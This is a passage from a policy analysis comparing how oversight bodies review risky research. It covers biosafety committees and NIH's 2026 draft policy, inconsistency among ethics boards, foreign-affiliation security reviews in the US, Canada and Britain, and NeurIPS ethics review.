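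The ratings don't establish that hiring more staff makes review better, because large teams tend to work at large institutions with more dangerous research, which have other reasons to be careful. The ratings are also people's opinions of their own workplaces. University respondents scored financial support for dual-use oversight at only 2.13 out of 5, against 2.87 for the programme controlling the most dangerous agents, which is backed by law. That comparison is more persuasive because similar people rated both kinds of oversight.

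Neither survey gave several committees the same protocol, so neither can show how often committees would decide differently. Some practitioners suspect that they often would. ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety staff, sent NIH anonymous comments from its members. One described "wildly different interpretations of laboratory safety" across states and types of institution, and nine colleagues liked the comment. Another member wanted an online tool that would set a compulsory minimum biosafety level from a microbe's properties, so that scientists and managers could not negotiate it. Others wanted to move away from lists and checklists and judge each experiment instead.

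In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group that opposed much of the research in question, attempted an early audit. It asked hundreds of committees for their minutes, which the guidelines required them to release on request. It reported that some committees seldom or never met, which would be a failure regardless of the group's bias, and that others kept minutes with too little detail to show what they had considered.

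### When many ethics boards review one study

The evidence is better for ethics boards, the committees that protect people who take part in research. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) reports how 43 clinics for American veterans handled the same low-risk study. One site exempted the study from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. Two sites picked at random would have treated it the same way about 56% of the time. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours seeking approval.

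Some of that variation could have had good local reasons, since clinics differ in their patients and staff. Shah, Whittle and colleagues (2004) removed that explanation in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards for Pediatric Research?* by asking 188 heads of ethics boards to classify the same procedures for children under the same federal standard. For an allergy skin test, 23% chose minimal risk, 43% a minor increase over minimal risk, and 27% more than a minor increase. Among those who chose one of the three, two people picked at random had about a 36% chance of agreeing, compared with 33% if everyone had guessed. They agreed far more about a single blood draw, which 81% called minimal risk. The respondents answered individually, and a full board might have reached a more typical answer after discussion.

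Biosafety committees probably agree more than ethics boards do on most projects. They start from a published list that sorts agents into risk groups, whereas ethics boards have no official list that assigns a risk category to a procedure such as an allergy test. Infection risks are also easier to measure than the clarity of a consent form. The comparison with ethics boards fits best on questions the list doesn't settle, such as the 72 hours in the neuroscientist's protocol. On those questions, a biosafety committee applies a standard much as an ethics board does, and its members have no more reason to agree than an ethics board's members do.

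Since January 2020, the US government has required most federally funded studies at several American sites to use a single ethics board, in response to the boards' inconsistency. This saves time and guarantees one decision per study, but that decision may still be wrong, and researchers can no longer use disagreement between boards to tell when a decision is doubtful.

### Who the reviewers work for

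Most members of a biosafety committee work for the institution whose research they can delay. A safety officer who holds up a famous scientist's project may annoy the people who set her budget. The institution can see what it loses with each week of delay, but not the accident that a delay prevents. One ABSA member complained that the person who hands out large grants and recruits star scientists may also oversee compliance, which creates "an incentive to ensure that everything is always in compliance."

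The rules cover the most obvious conflicts of interest. Members can't review projects they work on or have a financial interest in, but they can vote on a close colleague's project even if they may soon want that colleague's vote on their own. Under the draft, members who recuse themselves from a decision still count towards the quorum. NIH recommends that the quorum include someone from outside the institution but doesn't require it, so a committee could approve a project with no outsider present.

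Other institutions buy their reviews. Staff from Advarra, a firm that mainly reviews trials in which doctors transfer genes into patients, told NIH that more of these trials were taking place in small and sometimes rural clinics, which often have no biosafety expert (NIH, 2026). For such a clinic, a commercial committee may be much better than a local one made up of whoever is available. Commercial reviewers also aren't judging colleagues whose careers they might want to protect.

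But the firm's customers can take their business elsewhere. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested this with commercial ethics boards. Its staff invented a medical company and a study of a gel for surgeons to pour into patients' abdomens. Two boards rejected the study as unsafe. A third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously. One approval doesn't show how common lax boards are, but a sponsor needs to find only one lax board. Imperiale had a similar fear about journals, that authors would try one after another. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on commercial biosafety committees, which also have less room to be lenient because the risk groups limit how far they can lower their requirements.

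### Local knowledge and public minutes

Members of a local committee may know about problems that a distant expert does not, even if the expert knows more virology than any of them. For example, they may know that a particular freezer's alarm keeps failing, or that a laboratory has just lost its only experienced animal handler. The draft therefore lets a committee add precautions even to projects that NIH has approved. Local members can also visit the laboratory, and they are more likely than a national panel to notice when a colleague's approved project has become a different one.

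Working in the same building as the researchers gives committee members useful knowledge, but it can also bias them towards their colleagues. Publishing the committee's reasoning is one way to limit that bias while keeping the knowledge. Since 1 June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post the minutes of biosafety committee meetings on their own websites, even if an outside firm ran the meeting. Institutions may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but not the names of the members or the scientists in charge. Earlier minutes remain available on request.

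Records requests have exposed serious failures before. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a laboratory, and the university didn't tell the federal authorities, although the law required it to. The Sunshine Project discovered the infection the following year through a records request. The government suspended the university's work with the most dangerous agents, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

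Researchers could also use posted minutes for a proper study of consistency. They could collect every approval for AAV in mice and compare the biosafety levels, conditions and votes. They would have to allow for differences between experiments, and the minutes would not cover projects that scientists never registered. Some committees may also write blander minutes now that anyone can read them.

### NIH's draft replacement

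On 19 August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines. The draft covers laboratory research on human health that involves disease-causing microbes, genetically modified cells or organisms other than plants, toxins, or prions, the misfolded proteins behind some brain diseases. Under the current guidelines, a natural pathogen can fall outside NIH's requirements while a harmless bacterium with an added gene may fall under them, which makes little sense if the aim is to prevent infections. The draft also covers changes that scientists make without splicing DNA, such as passing a virus repeatedly through animals or exposing it to radiation. The University of Chicago's biosafety committee had suggested in February that radiation and chemical methods be considered, according to NIH (2026).

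A wider scope would give committees more projects to review. To handle them, NIH would allow delegated review, in which one committee member or a small group approves a project on behalf of the rest. The current guidelines forbid this.

| Who would have to approve | Examples in the draft |
|---|---|
| NIH and the committee | Agents too new to have a risk group or containment level; first requests to work with a group 3 or 4 microbe at a lower level |
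| The full committee | Natural group 3 and 4 microbes; gene drives; the most dangerous toxins; requests to lower containment for group 2 microbes |
| One member or a small group | Natural group 2 microbes; modified group 1 microbes; well-characterised cell lines; less dangerous toxins; disabled viruses that carry low-risk genes and don't insert them into a cell's own DNA |

A written category saves expert time because NIH has already decided that a class of work is low-risk, so the whole committee doesn't need to decide it again for each protocol. For example, if a committee's twelve members each spent an hour on every one of 240 new protocols a year, they would spend 2,880 hours in all. If 144 of the protocols qualified for delegated review and one member spent two hours on each, those would take 288 hours instead of 1,728. In the same total time, the committee could then give each of the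 other 96 protocols 27 hours instead of 12. Even if the wider scope brought in 120 more projects for delegated review, the committee would still have more than 24 hours for each of those 96.

Letting a single member approve work is only worthwhile if the work is low-risk, and the risks within group 2 vary widely. NIH's *NESBR Summary* (2026), a record of focus groups held before the draft, notes that the group spans "a large continuum" and that sending all of it to full committees might overburden them. ABSA wanted full review for any bacterium that resists several drugs. NIH made no such exception, so a single member could approve work with a natural group 2 strain that common antibiotics no longer kill. But ABSA would have let committees delegate review of familiar modifications of group 2 microbes, which NIH would generally send to the full committee.

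ABSA and NIH also disagree about who should set the criteria for delegated work. ABSA wanted each committee to write its own, to suit its members' expertise and the research it sees. NIH wrote one national list. A national list makes the treatment of the same experiment more consistent across institutions, but it can't take account of a committee that knows one pathogen unusually well or has nobody who understands viruses. Either approach still requires some judgment. The neuroscientist's virus, for example, would qualify for delegated review only if someone decided that part of tetanus toxin, behind a safety switch, was a "low-risk" gene.

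Committees that review animal research already delegate some reviews. FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, told NIH that this practice shortens waiting times while maintaining the quality of animal care. FASEB represents scientists who benefit from quick approvals, so its statement is better evidence about speed than about quality. On the animal committees, any member can also call for a full review before the delegated reviewer begins, a safeguard that the biosafety draft lacks. The draft lets the reviewer refer a project to the committee, but the other members learn of an approval only afterward. Restoring the earlier check would take each member a few minutes to read a list of titles.

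One part of the draft could waste much of the time that delegation saves. The current guidelines exempt most routine gene work in a harmless strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, but the draft would require approval for research with "genetically modified RG1 biological agents". The scope of this requirement is unclear, because the draft defines "biological agent" as a microbe that causes human disease, and RG1 microbes by definition don't cause disease in healthy adults. The draft also applies only to work with a "known or potential risk to human health", so one university might exempt the *E. coli* experiments while a more cautious one reviews thousands of them. ABSA had asked for some work of this kind to require only registration.

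### Local power, templates and accident reports

NIH would also give committees more power to relax containment. They could lower the level for group 2 microbes on their own, and for group 3 or 4 microbes if NIH had already approved the same lower level. NIH would publish its approvals so that other institutions could use them as precedents. The Chicago committee had asked for local power over containment, though it admitted that institutions vary in expertise. In NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026), microbiologists made a similar request on behalf of biosafety officers.

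Standard forms for minutes and accident reports would make the committees easier to compare. Institutions can currently use any format for incident records. Under the draft, they would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days. They would also have to post every incident report online, including reports of minor accidents that NIH never receives. NIH's *Draft Incident Reporting Template* (2026) calls for lay language so that the public can follow the reports.

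Publishing everything could backfire, because a laboratory that reports every mouse bite will look more dangerous than one that hides them. NIH has proposed a national centre to collect confidential reports of near misses, which would partly address this problem. NIH promises not to use those reports to punish anyone, provided that nobody was infected and nothing escaped. That protects institutions that report near misses, but a bitten technician whose case must go online still has a reason not to report it.

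The draft would do little about staffing. When NIH began this reform in September 2025, Bhattacharya invited institutions to reconsider whether their biosafety committees get resources equal to those of other committees (*NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight*). ABSA asked for clear expectations about funding. The draft promises guidance but sets no minimum staff or budget, so institutions whose committees have no full-time employee could leave them that way.

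It would also leave gaps in coverage. An institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its biomedical laboratory research, whoever paid for it, but a company with no NIH money could ignore it. NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026) records that Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for tighter control of pathogen research, wanted rules that apply to everyone and are based in law. NIH can't provide either by itself, because its power comes from its grants.

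Most published reactions predate the draft. In one of the few later ones, a September essay titled *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook*, Lingenfelter (2026) argues that "biology changes faster than categories do" and that comparable risks should get comparable oversight wherever they arise. Delegated review depends on categories, so NIH would have to keep revising them, and the draft includes no timetable for this.

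The consultation closed on 19 October. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026), a February presentation, had scheduled the final policy for the autumn, but NIH does not appear to have issued it by early December. The new rules would take effect six months after publication, so committees will work under the old ones until at least June 2027.

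## Research-security reviews of grant proposals

Research-security reviewers, who work in university offices and funding agencies, check whether a foreign government could exploit a project through the people working on it. They look up where senior researchers hold appointments, who else pays them, and whether they have disclosed this to the funder. Some also consider whether the field is sensitive, as AI usually is.

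The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, describes several cases on its website. In one, a professor's company took federal grants for work the professor knew researchers abroad had already finished. In another, a senior researcher lost four grants worth more than $1 million after investigators found foreign affiliations the researcher had hidden. Neither case depended on what the research could do.

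NSF assesses dangerous dual-use research separately from research security because a project can pose one risk without the other. A better battery may be worth stealing without being dangerous, and a team with no foreign ties could publish instructions for making a nerve agent. The two kinds of review overlap when a technology has military uses, because reviewers then have to predict what a result will make possible.

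### The Defense Department's matrix

The Defense Department pays for a great deal of unclassified university research. In June 2023 it issued its first department-wide matrix for reviewing proposals. According to department slides, officials wanted every part of the department to review proposals consistently.

The matrix is a table in which reviewers look up a researcher's foreign ties and find the required response. It covers funding, patents, links to organisations on 13 government lists, and talent programmes, which foreign governments use to recruit scientists who work elsewhere. A talent programme can count as "malign" if, for example, its contract forbids scientists to tell their employers about it. The version the Department of War (2026) released in March has three possible responses.

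| Response | Examples of what leads to it |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Taking part in a malign talent programme now; doing the proposed research with a listed organisation or its employees |
| Mitigation required | Within the past five years: an appointment at a listed organisation, a co-author at one, or money from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| No mitigation needed | No such ties within the past five years |

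The original matrix also had a milder grade, under which officials suggested precautions but did not require them. The University of Kentucky's *DoD 2025 Decision Matrix Update* explains that in May 2025 the department added a ban on joint projects with certain foreign academic institutions. The latest ban, which took effect by 8 May 2026, covers organisations of any kind on the 13 lists and the use of their equipment. The University of Illinois' *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix* (2026) describes the changes as more substantial than earlier ones.

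Finding the right row is close to following a written rule, although reviewers may have to interpret evidence such as a social media post. But the department leaves the choice of mitigation to each research programme, "on a case-by-case basis", and sets no scale of precautions. One programme manager could ask a scientist for an extra yearly disclosure, while another could insist that a scientist with an identical record leave the project.

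A recent co-author at a listed university makes mitigation compulsory, but reviewers should not reject a proposal on that basis. A particle physicist may share a paper with a thousand people, including some at listed universities she has never contacted, and the matrix does not state an exception for such cases.

Scientists have some protection. Congress has required the department to notify people it suspects of knowingly working with certain listed institutions and to set up an appeals procedure, according to the AAU, an association of research universities. Google's researchers had no comparable right when managers blocked their papers.

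The department does not appear to publish how many proposals its reviewers refuse or pass with conditions, or how long the reviews take. In January 2026 the Department of War announced a shared repository of risk reviews, and it also planned to develop automated vetting, according to Defence Connect's *US Department of War moves to protect research, prevent foreign influence*. Officials could use the repository to check whether programme managers treat similar researchers alike, which was the original purpose of the matrix.

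### NSF's TRUST process

NSF announced a different design in June 2024. Its *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024) describes a decision tree with branches for appointments, disclosure and national security.

Analysts in NSF's security office first check whether senior members of the team currently hold positions at certain organisations. Zhang (2024), in *Getting to ‘Yes’*, reports that these include Chinese military companies and foreign institutes that the Defense Department suspects of passing on technology improperly. The analysts then look for undisclosed appointments and funding. Both checks are close to written rules, since the analysts are establishing whether a scientist holds a post and whether they declared it. Someone still has to judge whether an omission was deliberate.

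For the national-security branch, a team of five or six people, including programme staff and subject experts, reads the analysts' findings and considers how the research could affect national security. The team meets only after scientific reviewers have recommended the proposal, so it spends no time on proposals that those reviewers reject. If the members see a serious risk, NSF works out a mitigation plan with the university.

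Rebecca Keiser, then NSF's chief of research security, said the agency wanted to "get to 'yes'", because scientists whose proposals it refused might look for money elsewhere. NSF might ask a team to give up a worrying source of funds or to report more often, or it might simply explain its concern.

NSF planned to pilot the process on quantum research during fiscal year 2025, then consider extending it to AI, microelectronics and biotechnology. In June 2025, Barber (2025), in *Research Security in Focus*, listed the pilot as "in progress" and gave no figures. NSF's research-security web page mentions policy changes from July 2025 but still describes the pilot as about to start, and it gives no numbers of cases, refusals or delays.

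Extending TRUST to AI would take much more work than applying it to quantum research. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes about $655 million for AI, nearly three times the amount for quantum research.

### Why national-security uses are hard to put in writing

A reviewer can usually find an appointment in a CV, but the military use of an early result may not exist for years. Keiser said that some cases are obvious, such as a quantum computer that could break standard encryption, but NSF mostly funds much earlier work. Suppose a team finds a way to keep vibration from disturbing quantum sensors. A geologist could use it to find groundwater, and a navy might use it to find submarines. A written category broad enough to cover the sensor would also cover much of the field, while a narrow one about submarine detection would miss it unless the applicants mentioned submarines.

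Congress asked the National Science Foundation (NSF) for a list of research areas that could affect national security. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, warned that such a list could restrict researchers too much or miss less obvious risks. NSF passed on the warning and told Congress that a list could do more harm than good. A precise list could also show rivals which applications worry American officials, much as the National Security Agency's encryption advice pointed cryptographers towards a weak algorithm.

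NSF instead has reviewers discuss scenarios to work out how to apply the national-security test. In effect, they are deciding what the test means after it has been adopted, as Schuett and colleagues recommended for new and poorly understood risks. But two teams could draw different lessons from the same scenario, and NSF has published no measure of how often they would agree.

Applicants may also learn to leave out worrying details. Kelvin Droegemeier, a former head of the White House science office, warned that they would write proposals to avoid a mitigation plan. The details might then surface only in annual reports, which get less scrutiny. Keiser replied that programme officers were increasingly flagging concerns themselves, but in the "vast majority" of those cases her office found no problem or one that fuller disclosure could easily fix. That many false alarms may be acceptable if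 a phone call can settle each one, but less so if each requires a panel meeting.

NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and funds more than 11,000. If five people each spent one hour on every proposal that NSF was about to fund, the work would take 55,000 hours a year, equivalent to about 30 full-time jobs. Keiser's office was "very nervous" about reviewing all of these proposals case by case.

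### Canada's two lists

Canada has written the kind of list that NSF advised against. Its policy on sensitive technology has applied to new federal grant competitions since May 2024. The policy uses two lists, one of technologies and one of research organisations with ties to foreign militaries or security services. The technology list has 11 categories, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Federal Policies*. Funders refuse a grant only if the project aims to advance a listed technology and someone on the project is affiliated with, or supported by, a listed organisation.

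Blocking only proposals that match both lists makes a broad technology list less burdensome than JASON feared. An AI researcher with no listed ties signs an attestation and proceeds, and a historian with a listed affiliation can still get a grant for archival work. US biology funding is stricter, because a partner on the government's list of entities of concern rules out even harmless research.

The organisation list works as a written rule, but the technology list contains a standard, because applicants must judge whether they are advancing a technology or only using it. The Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* treats a social scientist who sorts data with AI as only using it, but she must tell the funder if she makes advances in AI along the way. Social scientists who adapt a model to their own data could easily disagree about whether they are advancing AI. Officials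 tell applicants to lean towards caution. Twice a year, they also check a small random sample of funded applications, including whether applicants classified their research correctly.

Universities do much of the reviewing. In the policy's first year, the University of Calgary's security office checked 622 grant applications against it, according to the university's *Progress on UCalgary Research Security Project Objectives*. The office also wrote background reports on 852 organisations and other entities, for this and other purposes.

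Since July 2021, Canada has reviewed some projects with private-sector partners case by case. Applicants fill in a risk form, and funders' staff check it. The Government of Canada's *Risk Assessment Review Process* describes an internal committee that discusses each application that raises concerns and decides whether to seek security advice. If it does, Public Safety Canada, the federal department for national security, coordinates a review with the intelligence agencies.

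The results changed sharply after the first year. In the pilot, according to the Government of Canada, security officials reviewed 48 applications and found 32 too risky to fund. In the year to March 2024, according to its *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies*, funders referred 24 of 1,140 applications for security review and refused 4 on security grounds. Officials accepted the applicants' own precautions in 7 cases and wanted further precautions in 13. Nine of those 13 projects received funding, and the other four failed scientific review.

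Some of the drop came from adding a biomedical programme in which officials refused nobody. But the refusal rate for referred applications also fell in the programme that ran the pilot, from two-thirds to 4 in 14. Applicants may have learned to manage the risks, since 65% identified them accurately in the later year, up from 47%. They may also have dropped their riskiest partners before applying, or officials may have become more willing to accept conditions. Outsiders can't tell which of these explains the fall without the reasons for each decision. Refused applicants in the pilot found the process confusing and opaque, according to University Affairs' *Researchers decry a lack of clarity under national security risk assessments*.

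A security review takes about 10 weeks. In the year to March 2024, the programme that ran the pilot met its deadline for 74% of decisions that needed no security review but only 14% of those that did. Part of the problem was that its deadlines had allowed no time for the review.

### Britain's advice team

Britain's Research Collaboration Advice Team, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has advised universities since March 2022 on the security risks of working with foreign partners. Each university nominates a contact who takes questions to an adviser, and the university then decides what to do. The team does not make funding decisions.

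By March 2026 the Research Collaboration Advice Team had 19 staff and had worked with more than 155 institutions. It counts more than 3,800 engagements, including over 500 cases, and names AI among the topics it advises on most (Research Collaboration Advice Team, 2026). In its update, the team did not say how many projects universities changed or abandoned, or how long its advice took. It reports that universities have become more confident about managing the risks since 2023, but this is based on the universities' own survey answers.

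A university can describe a half-formed plan to an adviser without putting a grant at risk. Most of the detailed cases came from universities, which suggests they find the service useful. But a university that badly wants a rich partner doesn't have to ask for advice or follow it, and the advisers may never hear about the worst cases.

Other parts of the government do have binding powers. Researchers may need an export licence before sharing some technologies, and ministers can block certain deals under the National Security and Investment Act. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

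Canada drew on the British model when it created its own Research Security Centre. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of the Funding to Build Canada’s Research Security Capacity* found that universities valued having a named adviser to call, and that small and medium-sized universities relied on the advisers more than large ones did. The centre had only six regional advisers, and most regions had nobody to cover if an adviser took extended leave.

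### One AI project in four systems

Suppose a university team wants to train AI models that help groups of small drones search for earthquake survivors. Until three years ago, one co-investigator was a visiting professor at a Chinese university that is now on the American and Canadian lists. She declared the post at the time and has no other foreign ties.

| Reviewer | If her post ended three years ago | If she still holds it |
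|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Can fund the project, but only with mitigation | Cannot fund it if she counts as the university's employee; otherwise must require mitigation |
| NSF, if it extends TRUST to AI | Would not flag the post, but might worry about military drones | Would flag the post and might negotiate a mitigation plan |
| Canadian funders | Can fund the project once the researchers named in the application sign attestations | Cannot fund it until she gives up the post |
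| British advice team | Advises if the university asks | Advises if the university asks |

In two years the Defense Department will require no mitigation for the same post, although the software will be just as useful to an army. The department's definition of an affiliation also includes honorary positions but leaves out graduate students, so it would cover an honorary title she never used but not five years as a doctoral student at the Chinese university.

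The date an institution was listed also matters. The Defense Department checks past appointments against the lists in force at the time of review, so the co-investigator needs mitigation even if the university wasn't listed when she worked there. Canada applies the lists that were public on the application date and promises advance notice of changes. A Canadian researcher can become eligible by resigning from a listed institute, but resigning doesn't remove a past appointment from the Defense Department's review.

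The Canadian team might still wait a long time if a company joined, because funders could then refer the project for the ten-week security review. Public Safety Canada could ask for further precautions even though nobody had broken the rule on affiliations.

If a colleague with no foreign ties replaced the co-investigator, the Defense Department's matrix would require no mitigation, and Canadian funders would again require only the attestations. The British advisers might never hear of the project. Only NSF's national-security branch would call for a discussion of what the drones could do, and that branch might not yet cover AI.

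### What affiliations can and cannot reveal

Critics say that the lists flag affiliations but miss dangerous content, and the drone example supports them. But the lists were mainly meant to prevent theft and foreign interference, and a researcher's ties are relevant to both. The criticism is stronger when officials present an affiliation check as a test of whether the research is safe.

Checking affiliations also protects less when the research will be published openly. The Defense Department defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Keeping a foreign collaborator off such a project may protect unpublished data, practical know-how and a few months' lead, but it won't stop anyone from reading the finished paper, so reviewers need to examine the paper itself if its contents could be dangerous.

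Even for theft, affiliation is a weak signal if theft is rare. Suppose 5% of researchers have a listed affiliation, and 1 in 500 of them would pass on work improperly, compared with 1 in 5,000 of the rest. Among 10,000 researchers, a list would flag 500 people to catch one offender and miss about two others. These figures are invented, but they show that researchers with a listed affiliation could be ten times as likely to offend as others, and 499 of the 500 flagged would still be false alarms. The list would do even worse if offenders tried to avoid it. A foreign agency could work through an unlisted institution, and the Canadian government itself warns that unlisted organisations may pose risks.

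False alarms do little harm if they lead only to a short conversation, but much more if researchers lose grants or colleagues. They also affect some groups more than others. None of the four systems uses ethnicity as a criterion, and Canada tells universities that excluding people because of their ethnicity is discriminatory. But scientists who grew up or trained in China are more likely than others to have worked at a listed Chinese university, so a neutral rule can affect them far more often.

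Canadian officials have checked for discrimination by tracking success rates for applicants who identify as a visible minority. In the programme that ran the security pilot, their rate rose from 59% to 70% between the first two reporting periods. This is weak evidence that the reviews were fair, because security officials refused only four applications in the later period. Even if minority applicants had submitted only 300 applications and received all four refusals, those refusals would have lowered their success rate by little more than one percentage point. A useful test would compare referral rates for minority and other applicants with similar projects and partners.

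Success rates also leave out people who never apply. The University of Regina's *Newsline Research Security* (2025) summarised a conference report that described a "chilling effect" on collaboration and recruitment. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024) responded to a question about such an effect by stating that the department had received only about 5% of the applications that funders processed. That figure does not count researchers who drop a Chinese partner to avoid review. In the drone project, the team leader may find it easiest to choose a different co-investigator before anyone asks, and there would then be no refusal to record or appeal.

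### What applicants gain from a list

The Government of Canada's *Statement from Minister Champagne, Minister Holland and Minister LeBlanc on new measures* (2024) argued that public lists would let researchers "quickly and efficiently" find out whether the new requirements applied to them. A young scientist can check a list before accepting a foreign post, whereas a case-by-case panel may tell her years later that she made a mistake. A list can also protect scientists with foreign ties from a nervous administrator, because they can point out that their former university isn't on it.

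Lists provide much less certainty when officials have discretion over the consequences. Under the Defense Department's matrix, an applicant can predict that she will need mitigation but not what it will be, and she may have to satisfy several agencies. Keiser said it was "just not okay" for three funders to impose different mitigation plans on the same scientist at the same institution. She also feared that a fully uniform approach would sink to the "lowest common denominator", since agencies tolerate different amounts of risk. Agencies could share the facts about a researcher and agree on standard precautions for common cases while still making their own funding decisions.

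Applicants to NSF have the least guidance when a team considers the military uses of their work, which is also where a list would be least reliable. NSF could publish anonymised versions of its scenarios and the conclusions its teams reached, much as NIH proposes to publish its decisions on laboratory containment. NSF would have to leave out any scenario that revealed what the military wanted to build.

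## Ethics review at AI conferences and at Stanford

Research-security offices look into the people behind a project, but reviewers at AI conferences usually don't know who those people are, because authors submit papers anonymously. AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. One of the largest, NeurIPS, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Since 2020, NeurIPS reviewers have been able to flag papers that raise ethical concerns. Also in 2020, Stanford University began a slower review, in which a panel discusses each AI project with the researchers before they receive any money.

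### From the author's form to the chairs' decision

In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to write about the broader impact of their work, good and bad. A year later it moved to a checklist, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes as a series of yes/no questions on reproducibility, transparency and ethics. Authors must state whether their research conforms "in every respect" with the NeurIPS Code of Ethics and whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society, and must briefly justify each answer. *ARA* (2026) justifies its answer about the Code of Ethics in one sentence, stating that its authors reviewed and followed it.

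A clerk could apply only part of the checklist as a written rule, by checking whether the authors had filled it in and whether the paper has a passage on negative effects. Deciding whether research conforms to an ethics code takes judgment, and here the authors judge their own work. They can also truthfully answer yes to the question about negative effects if they describe a serious danger but do nothing to reduce it.

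Technical reviewers then assess the science and may flag the paper for ethics review. Flagged papers go to volunteers with expertise in subjects such as privacy, law and discrimination. NeurIPS asks these ethics reviewers whether the flagged concerns are valid, whether there are others, and whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risks. The ethics reviewers have wide discretion, but their review is advisory. In its latest call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the main programme committee's review as the "sole decision-making process" for accepting or rejecting papers. In rare cases the committee may reject a paper that has "grossly violated" the code.

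NeurIPS rejected its first papers on ethical grounds two years before it drafted that code. In a blog post, *The Ethics Board* (2021), a computer scientist wrote that he could not tell what criteria the organisers had used. He saw a fine line between enforcing professional ethics and "rejecting papers because you don't like the outcome". The organisers released a draft code in 2022 and the final one in 2023. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (2022), Luccioni, Raji and colleagues reported that people were still asking whether a technically sound paper could be rejected for ethical problems alone.

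### How many papers an ethics reviewer sees

NeurIPS has published ethics review figures for four years, but only those for the first two years include final decisions. It does not appear to have published any for 2024 or 2025.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged papers | Conditional acceptances | Rejections on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | No total; 13 had ethics reviews | 7 | 4 |
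| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 8 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | No figure | No figure |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | No figure | No figure |

The totals for 2022 and 2023 include a separate track for datasets. The 2021 total excludes that track's ten flagged papers, one of which the track's chairs rejected partly for ethical reasons. In 2022 the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four dataset papers and left the decision to the track's chairs. The number of flags in 2022 is uncertain, because that year's chairs reported 500 and their successors gave 474 in NeurIPS (2023) without explaining the difference.

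In 2020 ethics reviewers at NeurIPS examined about 0.14% of submissions, because they saw only flagged papers with strong technical reviews. In 2021 the organisers sent them every flagged paper, regardless of its technical quality, and 250 papers, or 2.7%, received at least one ethics review. Reviewers flagged about 4% of papers in each of the next two years. So in each of the four years, more than 95% of papers received a decision without an ethics review. Technical reviewers are supposed to consider the ethics of every paper, but the conference recruits them for their knowledge of machine learning.

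Most flags also have little to do with dangerous research. In 2023 reviewers flagged 76 of the 12,345 main-track papers, or 0.6%, over inappropriate applications or impact. More flags concerned bias or privacy, and others concerned matters such as copyright or plagiarism. A few recurring problems resemble the hazards that other screens are meant to catch. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) mentions systems for generating realistic fake text, faces and voices, as well as researchers who published attacks on working systems without properly warning the people responsible for those systems.

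The organisers rarely use their power to reject papers. Bengio and colleagues described ethics reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". In 2021, NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight papers, all of which eventually got in. The chairs rejected a ninth because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the deadline. Authors replied to only 140 of the 452 ethics reviews that year, or 31%. Nobody made the rest reply or revise their papers, though some may have revised without replying.

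The main track's flag rate fell from 3.48% in 2022 to 3.20% in 2023. The 2023 chairs saw the falling rates as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But they had also changed the form to require reviewers to name a specific area of concern. In 2022, reviewers had named no area in 80 of the 362 flags. Some reviewers with only a vague worry may have decided not to flag the paper, which could explain the whole fall.

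### Which papers get flagged

In 2021 the organisers gave 882 papers to two independent committees each, mainly to study how consistently they judged the science. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. The committees agreed on about 96% of the papers, nearly always because neither had flagged them. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.11, meaning they agreed little more than they would have by chance.

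These numbers also allow a rough estimate of how many papers the committees missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If every flag was correct, the same method suggests that about 170 of the 882 papers deserved one (23 × 22 ÷ 3). But when two ethics reviewers read a flagged paper, both found no ethical issue about 35% of the time. If that share of the flags was wrong and the three shared ones were right, about 70 papers deserved a flag, and each committee found about one in five of them. This estimate could be badly off because it depends on only three papers. It is also probably too low, since both committees are more likely to spot obvious problems than subtle ones.

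The ethics reviewers agreed with each other much better than the technical reviewers who referred papers to them did. When two ethics reviewers read the same paper, they disagreed about whether it had an ethical issue in about 26% of cases (an alpha of about 0.49). The weakest step in the process therefore seems to be the first, when a technical reviewer decides whether to flag a paper for ethics review.

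Some reviewers flagged papers for the wrong reasons, such as disliking how a paper presented its results. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of 419 flagged main-track papers. The form had no space for reviewers to explain why they had flagged a paper.

To catch papers that reviewers had missed, the chairs searched submissions for subjects such as facial recognition and for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Such a search is a written rule, like a list of pathogens. Unlike the committees, it always gives two copies of the same paper the same result, but it finds only what someone thought to include.

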